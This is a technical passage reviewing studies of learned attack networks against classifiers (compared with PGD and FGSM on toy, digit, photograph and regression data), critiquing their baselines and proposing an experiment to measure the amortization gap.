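Haldar and Song tested their method in 2023 on four simulated two-input datasets named circles, streaks, moon and polynomials. They trained an attack network together with a classifier for 100 epochs, with a budget of 0.2. The attack network received the true label and had a separate output branch for each class. For comparison, they trained a second classifier against PGD.

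Haldar and Song plotted arrows for the attack network's changes next to arrows for the loss gradient. With a Euclidean budget, the two sets of arrows looked essentially the same. With a max-norm budget, the attack network's arrows pointed along the diagonals, as the theory suggests. Haldar and Song took this as support for their approximation theorem, but the arrows show only directions, and the gradient at the original input needn't point toward the best change.

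Their network for the max norm can't use the full budget either. It computes a vector of Euclidean length $0.2\sqrt2$, clips each entry to 0.2, and multiplies the result by a learned factor below 1. If the vector points $10°$ away from a diagonal, one entry is at most 0.162, which is 19% below the budget of 0.2.

The attack network caused fewer errors than PGD on the circles and streaks datasets and about as many on moon. Haldar and Song report these results in plots, without a table of values. On all four datasets, the losses of the classifier trained against the network approached those of the classifier trained against PGD.

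The PGD baseline took 50 steps of size 0.01 from each of 10 starting points and kept the result with the highest loss. In the classification tests, however, it stopped as soon as the classifier made an error. This hardly affects the error count but can greatly reduce the loss it reaches. For example, suppose the made-up classifier with score $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.5$ is attacked at the input $(0.61, 0.5)$, with label 1 and a budget of 0.2. PGD started from the input itself stops after seven steps with a loss of 0.703, while FGSM uses the whole budget and reaches 1.083. Ten random starts raise PGD's typical result to only about 0.86. An attack network could therefore beat this version of PGD on loss without being close to the best attack.

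Haldar and Song also tried two regression datasets, Boston and Diabetes, with Euclidean budgets. At larger budgets, the attack network was stronger than PGD, which did not stop early in these tests. This may be because PGD, by their description, took signed steps, which suit the max norm. For a linear model with weights 3 and $-0.1$, signed steps under a Euclidean budget produce only 73% of the largest possible change in the prediction. With ten inputs, one of which matters far more than the others, this can fall to about a third.

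The classifier had only two inputs, so the experiment did not need to rely on PGD. For a max-norm budget of 0.2, a grid with spacing 0.002 covers all permitted changes with 40,401 points. Evaluating a small classifier at every point would have given the best attack, and therefore the amortization gap, almost exactly.

### Digits and photographs in 2017

In 2017, Hamm and Mehra compared FGSM with an attack network that takes labels as input and has three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. They tested both on classifiers of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with pixel values scaled to between $-1$ and 1. Some classifiers had been hardened by training on FGSM attacks with an added penalty on steep losses. The table gives the share of altered test images that the classifiers got wrong.

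| Data | Budget | Classifier | Error under FGSM | Error under attack network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.1 | Ordinary | 44.6% | 69.7% |
| Digits | 0.1 | Hardened | 2.5% | 49.8% |
| Digits | 0.4 | Ordinary | 98.5% | 100% |
| Digits | 0.4 | Hardened | 22.1% | 100% |
| Photographs | 0.05 | Ordinary | 76.6% | 50.4% |
| Photographs | 0.05 | Hardened | 48.1% | 34.3% |
| Photographs | 0.08 | Ordinary | 82.3% | 68.5% |
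| Photographs | 0.08 | Hardened | 46.2% | 60.7% |

On digits, the attack network caused far more errors than FGSM. Hamm and Mehra concluded that network-based and gradient-based attacks are different kinds of attack, but FGSM may have been too weak. They had retrained another digit classifier for 80 rounds on FGSM attacks with a budget of 0.4. FGSM computed from that classifier's own gradient caused only 3.1% errors, while changes computed from the original, undefended classifier caused 68.8%. The retrained classifier was still easy to fool, but its gradient no longer led a one-step attack to the harmful changes. PGD with random starts might have found them, as the attack network did, but Hamm and Mehra compared the network only with FGSM.

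On ordinary photograph classifiers, the attack network did worse than a single gradient step (FGSM). One possible reason is the network's small size. Each photograph has 3,072 values, but the network computes its changes from 300 hidden units. Its outputs therefore lie in a set of at most 300 dimensions before the budget is enforced, whereas FGSM can choose the sign of each value's change separately. This restriction adds to the approximation error.

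Hamm and Mehra also trained classifiers and attack networks together. On digits with a budget of 0.4, a classifier trained with ordinary alternating updates had an error rate of 89.7% under its attack network. Adding a penalty that discourages the classifier from settling where the loss is sensitive to the attack network's weights lowered the error rate to 36.4%. At budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, the penalty made little difference.

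On photographs, joint training gave almost no general robustness. Classifiers trained with the penalty had error rates of 24% to 27% under their own attack networks, close to the ordinary classifier's 22% on unaltered images. Under FGSM, they had error rates of 73% to 78%, nearly as high as the ordinary classifier's.

### What access to the gradient adds

In 2020, Jiang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against three attack networks. The first received only the image, the second also received the gradient of the loss at that image, and the third applied a gradient-fed network twice, recomputing the gradient in between. The max-norm budget was 0.031, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The table shows the resulting classifiers' accuracy under various attacks.

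| Attack used in training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | The attack network itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (earlier published result) | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | – |
| Network, image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | – | – |
| Network, image and gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 49.68% |
| Network, two gradient steps | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 52.71% |

The last two columns come closest to measuring a gap because they compare a learned attack with a many-step attack on the same classifier. PGD with 100 steps lowered accuracy by 2.0 percentage points more than the network with one gradient and 0.6 points more than the network with two. Both networks were stronger than PGD with 20 steps, so learning saved most of the gradient calculations.

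The true gap may be larger, because PGD always started within 0.0001 of the original image, a tiny fraction of the budget. Repeated runs from such close starting points are likely to end at similar local maxima.

Approximation theory suggests why the gradient helps so much. A network that receives the gradient can imitate FGSM by multiplying each gradient entry by a large number and applying tanh, which takes very few weights. Its approximation error therefore need not be much larger than FGSM's shortfall. A network that receives only the image has to store the information it needs about the classifier in its own weights, and this information keeps changing during joint training. Jiang and colleagues also found that training was unstable without the gradient.

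The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient, since the gradient also reveals the true label, which the image-only network lacks. In Hamm and Mehra's photograph tests, joint training with an attack network that received the label but no gradient gave little robustness, which suggests that the label alone isn't enough. However, their networks were much smaller and their budgets were different.

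Jiang and colleagues also tried an attack network that needs less computation and processes the image at reduced resolution. With gradient input, it produced a classifier with 53.02% accuracy under 20-step PGD, slightly better than the larger network's 51.17%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also optimizes each input separately, the smaller network's classifier did worse, with 42.72% accuracy compared with 53.5% for the larger network's.

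Training took 1,311 seconds per epoch with ten-step PGD, 618 with the larger gradient-fed network, and 294 with the image-only network.

### An experiment that would measure the gap

None of these studies measures the amortization gap as a function of the attack network's width, the amount of training data, or the distance from a jump in the best attack. Such an experiment needs a classifier whose best attack is known exactly. A two-class classifier with the score

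$$s = b - x^\top M x$$

would work, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues and the classifier predicts class 1 when $s$ is positive. For label 1, the cross-entropy rises with $x^\top M x$, which is a convex function, so some corner of a max-norm budget is a best change. With $D$ inputs there are only $2^D$ corners, or 1,024 for $D = 10$, and a computer can try them all. For label 0, the best change minimizes $x^\top M x$ within the budget, which standard methods for convex problems can do to high accuracy.

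The same calculation gives the distance to the nearest jump. Write a corner as $\varepsilon\sigma$, where every entry of $\sigma$ is 1 or $-1$. The change $\varepsilon\sigma$ raises $x^\top M x$ by

$$v(\sigma) = 2\varepsilon\,\sigma^\top M x + \varepsilon^2\,\sigma^\top M\sigma.$$

If $\sigma$ is the best corner, the distance from $x$ to the nearest input where another corner becomes equally good is

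$$\min_{\tau \ne \sigma} \frac{v(\sigma) - v(\tau)}{2\varepsilon\,\|M(\sigma-\tau)\|_2}.$$

For example, let $M$ have 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $x = (0.3, -0.19)$. The best change for label 1 is $(0.1, 0.1)$, and the nearest point where the best change jumps is only 0.009 from $x$. FGSM chooses $(0.1, -0.1)$ instead, so the experiment would also measure how far the usual baselines fall short of the best change.

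The experiment could use $D = 2$, 5 and 10, with several random matrices for each. The attack networks would receive the input and label, and their hidden layers would have between 16 and 4,096 units. Training sets would range from 100 to a million examples, with ten random starts for each setting. Evaluating each network on 100,000 fresh inputs would give the average shortfall a standard error of about 0.0003 if the shortfalls have a standard deviation of 0.1.

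Three comparisons would separate the sources of the gap:

- **Approximation:** Train each width on fresh examples at every step, and start some runs from a network already fitted to the known best changes. The smallest gap reached in any run is an upper bound on the approximation error for that width.
- **Finite data:** Train on $n$ fixed examples, again with some runs that start from the fitted network. Take the run with the highest training loss and compare its loss on fresh inputs with that of the best run in the approximation test.
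- **Optimization:** On the same $n$ examples, compare runs from ordinary random starts with the run that achieved the highest training loss.

Plotting the shortfall against the distance from a jump would show how the network fails there. If the network misplaces the jump slightly, the shortfall should be near zero at the true jump, because the competing corners do almost equal harm. If it blends the two corners into a small intermediate change, the shortfall should be largest at the true jump. A wider network could reduce either error, but longer training might be enough to correct a misplaced jump.

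The results could also show how much the approximation theorem overestimates the network size needed. Under Haldar and Song's bound, halving the probability of the excluded inputs takes four times as many weights for $D = 2$ and 1,024 times as many for $D = 10$. If this probability fell much faster as networks grew, the theorem would still hold, because it gives only an upper bound, but the bound would be a poor guide to network size. If it fell more slowly, that would suggest that training fails to find the good networks that exist.

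The best attack on real data is unknown, but a stronger baseline can give a useful lower bound on the gap between that attack and the attack network's. PGD should run from 20 random points spread over the whole perturbation budget, taking at least 100 steps suited to the norm from each and continuing after the first error. One more run should start from the attack network's output. Keeping the strongest perturbation found for each input, including the network's, ensures that the measured gap is never negative.

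GENADA's datasets would be a practical place to start. One could train on 50, 100, 200 and 400 of the Strawberry series and report both loss and errors for every attack network, with tanh and with sign. To measure how much the label and the gradient each help, the attack networks could receive the series alone, the series with the label, or the series with a gradient computed for the predicted class. That gradient contains no information about the true label.

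The distance to a jump can't be computed exactly for such classifiers, but a substitute is the difference between the highest loss that PGD finds from its random starts and the highest loss at a clearly different change. A small difference means that two attacks nearly tie, as they do near a jump. In the parabola example with a budget of 0.2, the losses at the two extreme changes differ by $0.8|x|$, which is proportional to the distance from the jump.
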